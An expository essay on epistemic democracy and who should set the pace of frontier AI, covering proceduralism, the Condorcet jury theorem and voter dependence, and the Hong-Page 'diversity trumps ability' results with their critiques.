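# Epistemic democracy and AI strategy: accuracy, legitimacy and who should decide

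## Epistemic democracy and the two aims it is meant to join

Epistemic democracy is the view that democracy is justified at least partly because it tends to reach correct or good decisions. Many defenders of democracy appeal only to fairness. They argue that people should have an equal say because they must live under common rules and disagree about what those rules should be. Epistemic democrats add that large numbers of people, by voting or arguing a question out together, get the answer right often enough for this to count in democracy's favour. Some of them think that citizens make better decisions than a government of experts would. This old dispute now applies to AI, where a handful of companies and governments are making decisions that will affect almost everyone.

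One such decision is whether to slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because the technology promises great benefits. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than Amodei and ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Rob Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that President Trump opposes both pacing and binding regulation.

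People make two separate demands of whoever decides how fast AI should advance. They want the right answer, a pace that is neither reckless nor needlessly slow, and they want it chosen by people entitled to decide for everyone else. If the heads of three companies privately agreed on exactly the best pace, outsiders could still object that nobody had authorised them. A scrupulously fair referendum, on the other hand, could choose a pace that ended in disaster. Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Those figures show what people want, but they don't establish which pace is safe or give anyone a mandate to impose one.

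Current proposals differ over who should decide as much as over what to do. Amodei would have a qualified agency set capability thresholds, and regulators could block any model that crossed them without a matching improvement in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang propose letting a citizens' assembly independent of companies and national governments decide. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI may become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). His remark leaves open who would act for society and how they would know the answer.

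### Fair procedures and good answers

Legitimacy is the moral right of a person or body to make decisions that bind others. It differs from perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that such a right exists. For example, people may believe that a popular dictator has the right to rule when he does not.

Pure proceduralists hold that a fair procedure is sufficient for legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Democracy* describes several arguments for this kind of view. Peter Singer argues that anyone who insists on arranging common affairs in their own way is in effect claiming to be dictator, and that an equal say is a fair compromise between these conflicting claims. Christiano argues that because people are biased and understand one another's interests badly, only an equal say lets all of them see that society treats them as equals. A proceduralist judging a decision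 about the pace of AI would ask whether the people affected had their say and whether the debate was open. If so, the proceduralist would hold that the decision binds even those who think it foolish. This view is attractive where people disagree deeply, because nobody has to establish which outcome is correct before accepting the result.

Epistemic democrats also need a procedure-independent standard, a measure of a decision's quality that does not depend on how the decision was made. A criminal trial is the usual model. The defendant either committed the crime or did not, whatever the jury concludes, and trial by jury is a good method so far as its verdicts match the facts. A procedure is truth-tracking if it tends to give the correct answer because that answer is correct, and does so more often than chance. A council that always picks the cheapest bridge will sometimes pick the safest one,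 but only by luck, since it would have picked the same bridge even if it were likely to collapse.

Siscoe's *Epistemic Democracy and the Truth Connection* defines the epistemic case for democracy as the claim that democracies track the truth better than other political institutions do, which is a much higher standard than doing better than chance.

Hannon's *Betting Democracy on Epistemology* separates the normative claim that democratic procedures must have epistemic value to be legitimate from the descriptive claim that they do have it. Epistemic democrats accept both. Someone who accepts only the descriptive claim thinks that democracies decide well but that their right to rule comes from elsewhere. Accepting only the normative claim gives a reason to look for a replacement for democracy. The most likely candidate is epistocracy, which means rule by those whom some test or authority judges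 to know more, or extra political weight for them. This possibility has long worried epistemic democrats themselves. David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, asks whether anyone who brings knowledge into the case for democracy will end up empowering a wise elite, though he thinks he can answer the worry.

### From Rousseau to Cohen

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762) contains an early version of the idea. Rousseau wrote that when an assembly votes on a law, citizens are asked whether it conforms to the general will, the community's will for its common interest, rather than whether they like it. Those who lose the vote should conclude that they were mistaken. He also thought the result would be best if informed citizens reached their views without communicating, since their small differences would then cancel out. Some scholars reject this epistemic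 reading and take the general will to be whatever a proper procedure produces.

The Marquis de Condorcet gave this idea a mathematical form in 1785, proving that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. John Stuart Mill trusted argument instead. He wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who hear opposing views gain the "opportunity of exchanging error for truth". He was defending free speech there rather than the vote, and two years later he proposed giving better-educated citizens extra votes. Mill is therefore an ancestor of both epistemic democracy and epistocracy. In 1927, John Dewey gave a different reason to include everyone: even experts who know how to solve a problem depend on the public to tell them where the trouble lies.

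Joshua Cohen turned these scattered thoughts into a definite position in 1986. He was answering the political scientist William Riker, who argued that votes cannot reveal a popular will because no reasonable voting rule reliably turns individual rankings of the options into a consistent collective ranking. According to *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (Schwartzberg 2015), Cohen replied that hardly any populists had defined the general will as the output of a voting rule, and that the more plausible ones treated majority judgement as an imperfect guide to something that exists independently of the vote.

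Cohen's epistemic interpretation of voting has three elements. The first is an independent standard of correct decisions, an account of justice or the common good that does not depend on current consensus or the outcome of votes. The second is a cognitive account of voting, on which a vote expresses a belief about what meets that standard rather than a personal preference. The third is that voters adjust their beliefs partly in light of what others believe, since other people's judgements are evidence. On this account, someone who votes to slow AI expresses a belief that slowing it would serve the common good. That belief can be mistaken, and a large vote the other way is some reason to reconsider it.

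### Two groups with different complaints

Longtermists hold that people should give great weight to how their choices affect the distant future. Some of them, along with others who share this concern, work on longtermist epistemics projects, which aim to improve forecasting, fact-finding and collective reasoning, increasingly with AI tools. Supporters of these projects fear that a civilisation could make an irreversible mistake about AI simply because those in charge misjudged the facts. They want institutions above all to get hard questions right, so a small panel with an excellent record might satisfy them. Appealing to the public does not require trusting its judgement, either. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with longtermist roots, calls for mass pressure on politicians to slow AI down. It explains how readers can spread that conclusion rather than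 asking the public to reach one.

Participatory movements seek direct public influence over technology through online deliberation, public input to AI developers, and citizens' assemblies. Assembly members hear evidence, deliberate, and make recommendations or decisions. They are chosen by lottery, which political theorists call sortition, usually with some balancing so that they resemble the population. These movements' complaint is about power. Isabelle Freiling, a communication scholar whom KSL interviewed for *As US pushes to 'win' AI race*, wants broad public debate on AI rules because it would give regulation legitimacy and because AI affects different parts of the public differently. She says nobody would let Exxon decide how to regulate oil, an objection to the company's conflict of interest rather than its knowledge of oil.

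### The shared-goals argument

These two groups could want different institutions, one a body of proven forecasters and the other a body of ordinary citizens. The shared-goals argument is an attempt to show that they need not:

1. Decisions about AI have better and worse answers, by a procedure-independent standard.
2. Inclusive deliberation and voting find the better answers more reliably than any feasible form of rule by experts.
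3. This advantage holds for the questions that AI strategy must settle.
4. Accuracy together with inclusion makes the resulting decisions legitimate.
5. So people who want accurate decisions and people who want public control both have reason to back the same institutions.

The word "feasible" in step 2 limits the comparison to experts whom some real process would select, with all their interests and blind spots. The conclusion is also modest, because other considerations, such as cost or delay, can outweigh a reason to back an institution.

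### Whether political questions have correct answers

Many people would object to step 1. Siscoe reports a common criticism that it makes no sense to call a policy "true". The legal theorist Hans Kelsen went further in 1955, writing in a passage Hannon quotes that democracy would not be possible if there were an objective common good that people could know. Both objections draw on the observation that citizens want different things. A patient who hopes AI will cure her disease and a parent who fears losing control of it may agree on every fact and still disagree about how fast AI should be developed.

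Part of the reply is that political decisions contain questions of fact. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Whether evaluators can find dangerous behaviour in that time is a technical risk question, meaning a question of fact about how AI systems behave or will develop that requires specialised evidence to answer. It has a correct answer even if nobody knows it yet. How much danger to accept in order to get cures sooner, and who should bear that danger, is a value question. The objection applies only to the claim that value questions have correct answers.

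Even there, the way people argue counts against it. José Luis Martí points out that anyone who gives reasons for a policy is trying to show that it is better than the alternatives, and cannot mean only that it will win the vote. This shows that participants in politics presuppose a standard other than the vote, though it doesn't prove that they are right to do so.

A more durable reply is to claim less. Landemore distinguishes a strong view, that politics aims at the truth about what is best, from a weak one, which requires only that some decisions avoid major harms and others do not. Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) lists such harms: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. Any reasonable account of justice or the common good will rank a policy that leads to famine below one that averts it, other things being equal. People can therefore test governments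 against this standard without first agreeing on a theory of justice. Amartya Sen did so when he observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Sen's explanation is that elections and newspapers give politicians an incentive to respond to the poor. His observation is good evidence that a minimal standard exists and that democracies can meet it, but much weaker evidence that voters are good at finding the truth.

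Gerald Gaus objects that even this list is disputable, since some wars are just. Felix Gerlsbeck answers such difficulties by asking only whether a decision improved a situation that most people agreed was bad. For example, people who cannot agree whether tax cuts or public spending would best revive a sluggish economy can still agree that it has revived.

For AI, the minimal standard is useful in extreme cases. Anyone would count human extinction or a permanent loss of control as a disaster, so a pace of development that makes either more likely is worse unless something else makes up for it. But each side in the dispute over slowing down can cite a disaster it wants to avoid. Amodei fears both reckless development and authoritarian states developing powerful AI first, and the minimal standard does not settle how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other. Decisions also have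 to be judged by the evidence available at the time. A reckless policy that happens to end well was still a bad decision, so accuracy is hard to assess afterwards.

Sean Ingham objects that if democratic procedures found correct answers, disagreement should end faster than it does. If a citizen is 90% sure that slowing AI is right, and a vote with a 99% chance of finding the correct answer goes against her, the rules of probability imply that her confidence should fall to about 8%. If the vote is only 60% reliable, it should fall to about 86%, though further independent votes against her would lower it more. Nobody expects one referendum to settle a moral dispute like this. This is a problem for anyone who claims that majorities are almost certainly right on contested value questions. It is a weak objection to the claim that democracies are modestly reliable at avoiding disasters, because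 citizens can reasonably doubt how reliable any particular vote was, and real votes are seldom independent trials of the same question.

Some philosophers would rather not assume that a correct decision exists apart from the process used to reach it. Fabienne Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, calls any epistemic theory that refers to such a decision the "standard account". On her alternative, a decision is legitimate if the process that led to it was fair both politically and as an inquiry. People who care about AI going well could not easily accept this, because they are concerned with what happens after the decision.

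Step 1 is therefore defensible if it claims only that some decisions about AI are better than others on any reasonable view, and that many more have correct answers once people have settled on their aims. The argument still needs the other premises, and the two groups depend on them differently. People who care chiefly about accuracy have no reason to join supporters of public control unless inclusive procedures outperform feasible experts, and do so on AI strategy in particular; success with schools or roads would not be enough. Supporters of public control could give up both claims and appeal to fairness instead, but they would then be asking the other group to accept worse answers for the sake of inclusion. The argument also needs the premise about legitimacy, because without it a citizens' assembly might give excellent advice and still have no right to bind a company or country that disagreed.

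## Majority voting and the Condorcet jury theorem

The shared-goals argument depends on inclusive procedures outperforming feasible experts. For voting, the best-known support for this claim is Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin 2001) calls "the jewel in the crown of epistemic democrats".

The theorem applies when a group chooses by majority vote between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Every voter must have the same probability p of choosing the correct option, called the voter's competence, and p must be greater than one half. The voters must also be independent, meaning that, given the facts of the case, one voter's error makes another's no more likely. The majority's probability of being right then rises with the size of the group and approaches 1.

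### The formula and some numbers

Suppose that three people vote and each has a 60% chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, which is 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 0.432, because any one of the three may be the person who errs and each of these cases has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a little better than one person alone. For any odd number of voters n, the same method adds up the probabilities of all the results in which more than half of them are right:

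Pₙ = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

Two extra voters can change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote. They correct a wrong majority when both are right, and overturn a correct one when both are wrong. The ratio of corrections to reversals is p to 1 − p. When p is 0.6, corrections are one and a half times as likely as reversals, so accuracy rises.

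Accuracy approaches 1 because of the law of large numbers. The expected lead of the correct votes grows in proportion to group size, while random variation grows only with its square root. If 1,001 voters are each right with probability 0.51, about 510 of them should vote correctly, ten more than half. Chance typically shifts the count by about 16 votes either way, so the majority is still wrong about a quarter of the time. Among 100,000 such voters, about 51,000 should vote correctly, 1,000 more than half, and the typical variation is only about 160 votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, put the accuracy of that majority at about 0.99999999987.

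The formula gives very different results for different groups:

| Competence of each voter | Number of voters | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 101 | 0.84 |
| 0.55 | 1,001 | 0.999 |
| 0.51 | 1,001 | 0.74 |
| 0.45 | 101 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 11 | 0.99 |

When p is below one half, the majority's accuracy approaches 0 as the group grows. A majority of 101 voters with a competence of 0.45 is far less likely to be right than any one of them alone. List and Goodin report that Gaus sees no reason to think that people are generally more likely than not to be right, and election results cannot settle the question. Robert Goodin and David Estlund pointed out in 2004 that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, the theorem's logic implies that average competence was either 0.60 or 0.40, but the split does not show which.

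The eleven experts in the table are more likely to be right than 101 voters with a competence of 0.55, but less likely than 1,001 of them. The two groups are equally accurate at a little over 500 voters. If the voters' competence is only 0.51, it takes about 13,000 of them to match the experts. The theorem supports adding people who are as competent as those already voting, but a comparison between the public and a panel also depends on how competent each is, so defenders of epistocracy can use the same calculations.

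### Voters who share a source

These figures all assume that people judge independently. Suppose instead that with probability c everyone follows one shared source, such as a newspaper, a party leader or an AI adviser, and that the source is right with probability q. The rest of the time they judge independently. The majority's accuracy is then cq + (1 − c)Pₙ. Since Pₙ is at most 1, accuracy cannot exceed cq + (1 − c), however many people vote.

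If c is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the ceiling is 0.8. If each voter is right with probability 0.55 when judging for themselves, 101 voters reach 0.72 and 1,001 voters reach almost 0.8, so a million more would add almost nothing. The group could pass 0.8 only by following the source less often or by finding a better one.

*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025), a study of online organisations run by their members' votes, describes an extreme case with 3,000 voters, each right with probability 0.525. If they judge independently, their majority is right with probability 0.997. If they all rely on the same internet post, they all vote the same way, and the probability is only 0.525. Voters who share a source can also do harm, because they would outvote a better-informed voter, who is right 73% of the time, whenever they disagreed.

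Keeping voters apart does not guarantee that their votes are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and doesn't let them talk to one another. If they all read the same figures, and the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will be wrong together. A theory they all learned as students could have the same effect. Similarly, the secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but they still see the same news.

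In 1992, Krishna Ladha made dependence easier to measure by describing it through the correlations between pairs of votes. He showed that a majority can still be more accurate than a single voter if the average correlation is low enough, with the threshold depending on the voters' competence. As the electorate grows, random variation in the share of correct votes shrinks towards zero if votes are uncorrelated, but levels off above zero if the average correlation is positive. If the remaining variation is as large as the margin by which voters' accuracy exceeds 50%, even a huge electorate will often be wrong.

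*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, September 2026) connects these correlations to an older model of influence, in which each voter separately decides whether to follow an opinion leader, doing so with probability π and otherwise judging alone. When the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². Unlike voters who all switch to a shared source together, these voters can still approach certainty as a group, because enough of them may judge for themselves each time to outvote a mistaken leader. But π has to stay below a threshold, which is about 0.09 for two options and a competence of 0.55. This corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.01.

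With slightly more influence than that, the electorate is, in the limit, only as reliable as its leader, who is right 55% of the time. If each voter follows the leader one time in ten, then whenever the leader is wrong only 49.5% of voters can be expected to vote correctly, and a large enough electorate will go wrong too. When the leader is right, so is the electorate. More competent voters can withstand more influence, and at a competence of 0.8 the threshold rises to 0.375. A small correlation therefore matters most for barely competent electorates, which have the most to gain from large numbers.

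### Unequal voters and more than two options

Real voters differ in competence. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved in 1989 that, if votes are independent, the majority still approaches certainty as the group grows, as long as average competence stays above one half, a result recounted in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026). But when competence varies, adding voters can make the majority less accurate, even if each new voter is better than a coin toss. If an expert is right with probability 0.9, adding two people who are each right with probability 0.6 lowers the accuracy of the decision from 0.90 to 0.79, because they outvote the expert more often when she is right than when she is wrong.

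If everyone's competence is known, the best response is to weight the votes. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the ideal weight for an independent voter with competence p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), as Strnad explains. This gives the expert a weight of about 2.2 and each newcomer about 0.4, so six newcomers would have to agree to overrule her. A person whose competence is 0.5 gets no weight. Equal votes are therefore not generally the most accurate when people's abilities are known to differ.

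The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes two ways to still defend larger groups. One is to draw members at random. A committee that adds its most competent people first becomes less competent on average as it grows, but a larger random draw from the same population has the same expected average competence as a smaller one. The theorem is therefore a more natural argument for enlarging a citizens' assembly than for enlarging an expert panel. The other is to argue that nobody knows individuals' competence well enough to weight their votes by it. For example, excluding people without a degree might remove some of the most competent voters.

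In Karge's model, voters answer a series of practice questions, learn from feedback how reliable they are, and abstain from the final vote if they are not confident enough. The probability that the majority of the remaining voters is right still approaches 1 as the group grows. The model is hard to apply to politics because citizens rarely find out whether their past votes were right, and their record on one kind of question may be a poor guide to their reliability on another.

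Many decisions also involve more than two options. List and Goodin extended the theorem to plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. Each voter need only be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. Suppose each voter picks the correct one of three options with probability 0.40 and the other two with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. The correct option wins outright with probability 0.61 among 51 voters and 0.965 among 1,001, even though every voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, however, the correct option wins outright less than half the time among 1,001 voters.

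This relaxation is important because a competence above one half is a demanding requirement when voters choose among five policies. But the relaxed condition fails if voters are more likely to pick one particular wrong option than the correct one. If 40% of voters tend to pick the correct option and 45% the same wrong one, a large electorate will almost certainly choose wrongly. The wording of the question also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a panel asked whether the world will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees. Even if it will, most competent members may vote no, because the evidence will fit many nearby figures equally well.

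All these versions also assume that people vote for what they believe. In the 1990s game theorists noticed that a juror who wants only a correct verdict might not. Suppose she sits on a jury of nine and thinks the defendant guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight are split four to four, in which case four competent colleagues think him innocent. That might persuade her to vote for acquittal, and if everyone reasoned this way, the jury would acquit a man whom all its members thought guilty. This is probably a minor problem in a large electorate, because a single vote is so unlikely to be decisive that even a slight preference for voting honestly outweighs such reasoning.

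### Why competence and independence conflict

The original theorem assumes that people are both competent and independent. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that choosing cases that meet both conditions is harder than it looks, because the usual defences of the two conditions rely on different ideas of probability.

The judges on a court are usually thought competent because they get most cases right. This means that each judge is likely to be right about a case picked at random from a large class, which is plausible. But the judges' errors across that class are not independent, because in some cases the evidence is misleading, as when an innocent man confesses to protect the real murderer. If one judge gets a case wrong, it is more likely to be a case of this kind, so her colleagues are more likely to have got it wrong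 too.

One can restore independence by holding fixed everything that influences more than one judge, including the evidence, their discussion and even the temperature of the room. The remaining causes of error, such as sleeping badly or missing a witness's remark, are private to each judge, so they give no reason to expect the judges to err together. But the judges' competence must then be assessed for this particular case and its evidence, and if the confession is false, they are probably not competent.

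Nobody can check this without already knowing the answer. An observer may see that the evidence points strongly to guilt and infer that nearly every judge will convict. She can then infer that their competence in this case is close to 1 if the man is guilty and close to 0 if he is innocent, but his guilt is what the court is trying to determine. Dietrich concludes that "one cannot have it both ways". We are hardly ever entitled to assume both conditions, even though both may hold in an easy case, so we cannot use the theorem to conclude that a particular majority is right.

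### A theorem with a limit below 1

Dietrich and Spiekermann respond by changing the conditions. They require independence only once all common influences are held fixed. They also let competence vary from case to case, so it may fall below one half when the evidence misleads. They require only that high competence be at least as common as correspondingly low competence. For example, voters must have a competence of 0.6 at least as often as 0.4, and 0.7 at least as often as 0.3.

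Under these conditions larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy approaches a limit that is normally below 1. The limit is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they are neutral, because in neutral circumstances the group is right half the time. Dietrich and List had found a similar limit in 2004 for jurors who all see the same evidence. As such a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

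Suppose the evidence helps in 70% of cases, giving each voter a competence of 0.6, and misleads in the other 30%, giving each a competence of 0.4. One voter is right 54% of the time. A majority vote is right 60% of the time with 11 voters and 69% with 101, but no number of voters can raise this above 70%. Anyone who applied Condorcet's original theorem to the average competence of 0.54 would expect a majority of 1,001 voters to be right more than 99% of the time.

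The weaker condition on competence can still fail. It does so if the proportions stay the same but helpful evidence raises competence only to 0.55 while misleading evidence lowers it to 0.2. A group of three is then slightly less accurate than one person, at about 43% against 44.5%. So even the modest claim that larger groups do better depends on misleading evidence not being much more powerful than helpful evidence.

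Dietrich and Spiekermann think that deliberation and education may be crucial, because the accuracy of crowds has a limit in their version of the theorem, and improving the evidence or people's understanding of it can raise that limit. In Condorcet's framework, discussion seems to threaten independence for no gain, since a large enough crowd is almost infallible anyway. Discussion does not break Dietrich and Spiekermann's independence condition, because it is one of the common influences they hold fixed.

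Whether discussion helps a group depends on what its members share. If everyone hears everything that anyone knows, each voter can judge from all the evidence. But Strnad notes that if one striking claim spreads easily and other information does not, that claim can drown out the rest and leave the group worse off than if its members had never spoken.

### What is left for democracy

In *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann argue that the theorem still supports democracy after these corrections. They accept that voters share evidence and that large majorities can be wrong. But if voters tend to read the evidence as an ideal judge would, a large majority will almost certainly reach that judge's conclusion, and no ruler with the same evidence could be expected to do better. They also argue that having many voters can make up for much individual ignorance,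 so an elite has to be far more competent than the public to make better decisions.

Their argument is strongest when the public and the experts work from the same evidence. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that the evidence helps 70% of the time, and that eleven experts read it much more sharply than ordinary voters. Each expert has a competence of 0.8 when the evidence helps but, because they follow it so closely, only 0.2 when it misleads. The experts' majority is right about 70% of the time, against 69% for 101 ordinary voters. Their skill adds almost nothing because both groups rely on evidence that misleads 30% of the time.

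If the experts can also run tests or see confidential data, and their evidence misleads them in only 20% of cases, their accuracy rises to 79%. No number of voters relying on the poorer evidence can match that. The public could catch up only if voters had access to the experts' evidence and could interpret it correctly more than half the time.

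## Cognitive diversity and the claim that it beats ability

The jury theorem applies only after someone has chosen the options to vote on. It does not help anyone find new and better options, which is a large part of political work. For example, a city that wants less traffic needs a workable plan before anyone can vote on it.

People who want to include everyone in this kind of work appeal to cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page report that under certain conditions a random group of problem solvers beats a group of the individually best ones, which they sum up as "diversity trumps ability". A University of Michigan news release about the study, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*,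 explains that this diversity is not necessarily a matter of race, gender or age.

Lawyers cited the result to the US Supreme Court in support of diversity in the armed forces. Political theorists have typically taken it to favour democracy over epistocracy, according to *Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018). The result consists of a computer simulation and a separate theorem, which people often cite as if they were one thing, although they depend on different conditions.

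### The simulation

The simulation represents a problem as a ring of 2,000 points. Each point is a possible answer with a random value between 1 and 100, and a higher value means a better answer. Because the points form a ring, point 5 is ten steps after point 1,995.

Each agent is a search rule made of three different numbers between 1 and 12, in a fixed order. There are 12 × 11 × 10, or 1,320, such rules. For example, suppose the agent (4, 12, 5) starts at point 112, which has a value of 80. It checks the point four ahead, 116, and moves there only if the value is higher. It then does the same from its current point with twelve, then five, then four again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. If points 116, 124 and 117 are all worth less than 80, it never leaves point 112, even if point 119 is worth 97. An agent's score is the average value of the points where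 it stops, across all 2,000 starting points.

The agents in a group take turns searching. Each continues from the point where the previous one got stuck, and they keep going until none of them can find a higher point. If the group in the example included another agent with a 7 in its rule, that agent would find point 119.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the experiment on 1,000 random rings. The nine agents with the best individual scores averaged 92.53 as a group, and nine random agents averaged 94.82. The random group scored higher in 97.6% of the runs. Hong and Page's results for groups of ten were similar. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, report them as 92.56 for the best agents and 94.53 for the random ones.

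In his lecture slides, Page calls the random group's margin over the best group "substantial", while Grim and colleagues put it at roughly 2%. Both descriptions are fair. The margin is little more than two points, but that is nearly a third of the gap between the best group's score and the best possible score, which is about 100.

The random group wins because the best agents are too similar. On one of the rings, all nine of the best rules contained both 4 and 12, and together they used only five different numbers, so that group could try only five distances from any point. A random rule omits a given number with probability 0.75, and nine random rules all omit it with probability 0.75⁹, or about 0.075. Nine random agents therefore have on average about eleven of the twelve possible steps, and they probably have another step to try wherever the best group gets stuck.

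*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* attributes the random group's success partly to the wider ground a diverse group explores, and partly to the tendency of agents who excel at the same task to search in similar ways. Reijula and Kuorikoski give a more deflating explanation. In nearly half of the random groups of ten, the members together had all twelve steps. Such a group can try everything that any agent in the simulation could try, so it would be surprising if a group with five or six steps did as well.

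### The theorem and a small example

Hong and Page offer their theorem as an explanation of the logic behind the simulation. It applies to any problem with a finite number of possible answers, and its main conditions are these:

- All agents value every answer in the same way, and one answer is the best.
- No agent ever replaces an answer with a worse one.
- No agent reaches the best answer from every starting point.
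- From every answer except the best, at least one agent can find an improvement.
- One agent has a higher average score than any other.

The agents again take turns, each starting from the answer the last one reached, and a second turn by the same agent achieves nothing unless another agent has moved in between. Hong and Page compared two groups of equal size. The first is drawn at random from the available agents, and the second consists of the best performers in a separate, larger pool drawn from the same agents. Either draw can pick the same agent any number of times. They proved that, with probability 1, there are group and pool sizes at which the random group outperforms the group of best performers.

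*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand, with four possible answers, a to d, and three solvers. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting point.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
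| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best individual. It ends at b, b, d and d, so its average is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.75. Solvers 2 and 3 each average 0.6875. Together the three always reach d. From a, for example, solver 1 moves to b, solver 2 moves to c, and solver 1 moves to d.

The group would do just as well without solver 3, as the averages for smaller teams show:

| Team | Average value reached |
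|---|---|
| Solver 1 alone | 0.75 |
| Solvers 1 and 3 | 0.75 |
| Solvers 2 and 3 | 0.8125 |
| Solvers 1 and 2 | 1.00 |

Solvers 2 and 3 are equally good on their own, but only solver 2 can help solver 1. Solver 1 gets stuck at b, and solver 2 can get from b to c. Solver 3's only move is from a to b, which solver 1 can already make. Being different from the best solver is therefore not enough to help it.

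Romaniega writes that a group without solver 1 could not outperform it in this example. This is wrong on the averages that define performance in the theorem, because solvers 2 and 3 together score 0.8125 and solver 1 scores 0.75, even though the pair reaches d only when it starts there. The two weaker solvers beat the strongest one because each can make a move that the other can't.

### Thompson's objections

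*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by Abigail Thompson, is the best-known attack on the result. Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, argues that the theorem does little more than restate its own conditions. If every answer except the best has at least one agent who can improve on it, and no agent ever makes an answer worse, then all the agents together must eventually reach the best answer. If no agent can reach it alone from every starting point, it follows without further mathematics that the whole group beats the best individual.

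She also found a mistake. Hong and Page had not required different answers to have different values. Without that requirement, an agent may move to a different answer that is only equally good. In Thompson's counterexample, a group that starts from either of two equally good answers can only go back and forth between them, so it does no better overall than its best member alone. Adding the requirement repairs the theorem.

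Her complaint about copies is more serious. Suppose there are six agents, one for each face of a die, and agent 1 is the best. If we pick a random group by throwing the die fifty times, it will almost certainly include all six. If we instead throw the die 10,000 times and keep the fifty best agents that come up, we will almost certainly get fifty copies of agent 1, who achieve no more than one copy would. The random group wins because it has six different members instead of one repeated fifty times. In his 2007 book *The Difference*, Page applied the theorem to an employer choosing two hundred people from thousands of applicants. But no employer who ranked the applicants would end up with two hundred copies of the same person, and people who resembled one another could at least divide the work.

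The theorem does not apply to the simulation either. The nine best agents in the simulation use nine different rules, and the groups are far too small for the proof to hold. The theorem also requires that some agent can always find an improvement, and Grim and colleagues acknowledge that this condition fails. No agent can look more than twelve points ahead, so every agent gets stuck at any point that is at least as high as the next twelve. On a random ring, this happens at about 160 of the 2,000 points (8%), but only about 20 points have the top value of 100.

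Thompson's last main objection is that Hong and Page's simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two rules by counting the positions in which they differ. If diversity in this sense explains why random groups do well, groups with the highest possible diversity should do even better. Thompson built several such groups of ten, and every one scored below the median of 200 random groups. She adds that one could just as well call the number of differing positions "hostility" and claim that hostile teams perform best.

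### Kuehn, Singer and Romaniega

Daniel Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity and thinks she fails to appreciate how social scientists use mathematics, though he finds considerable value in her discussion of randomness. He is right about validity, since the corrected theorem is true, and an easy proof is not in itself a defect. But how much we can learn about real groups from the theorem depends on whether its conditions describe them, which a valid proof does not establish.

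Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, disputes even that point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). As Grim and colleagues report, he shows that on some measures of diversity, diverse groups are clearly stronger than random ones. Thompson's groups did badly because Hong and Page's measure of diversity is poor. It gives the rules (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) the highest possible diversity, although both contain the same three numbers. In Thompson's runs, where the numbers went up to 20, ten rules could score the maximum with only ten different numbers, whereas ten random rules would use about sixteen. When Grim and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many different numbers as possible, these groups did significantly better than random ones.

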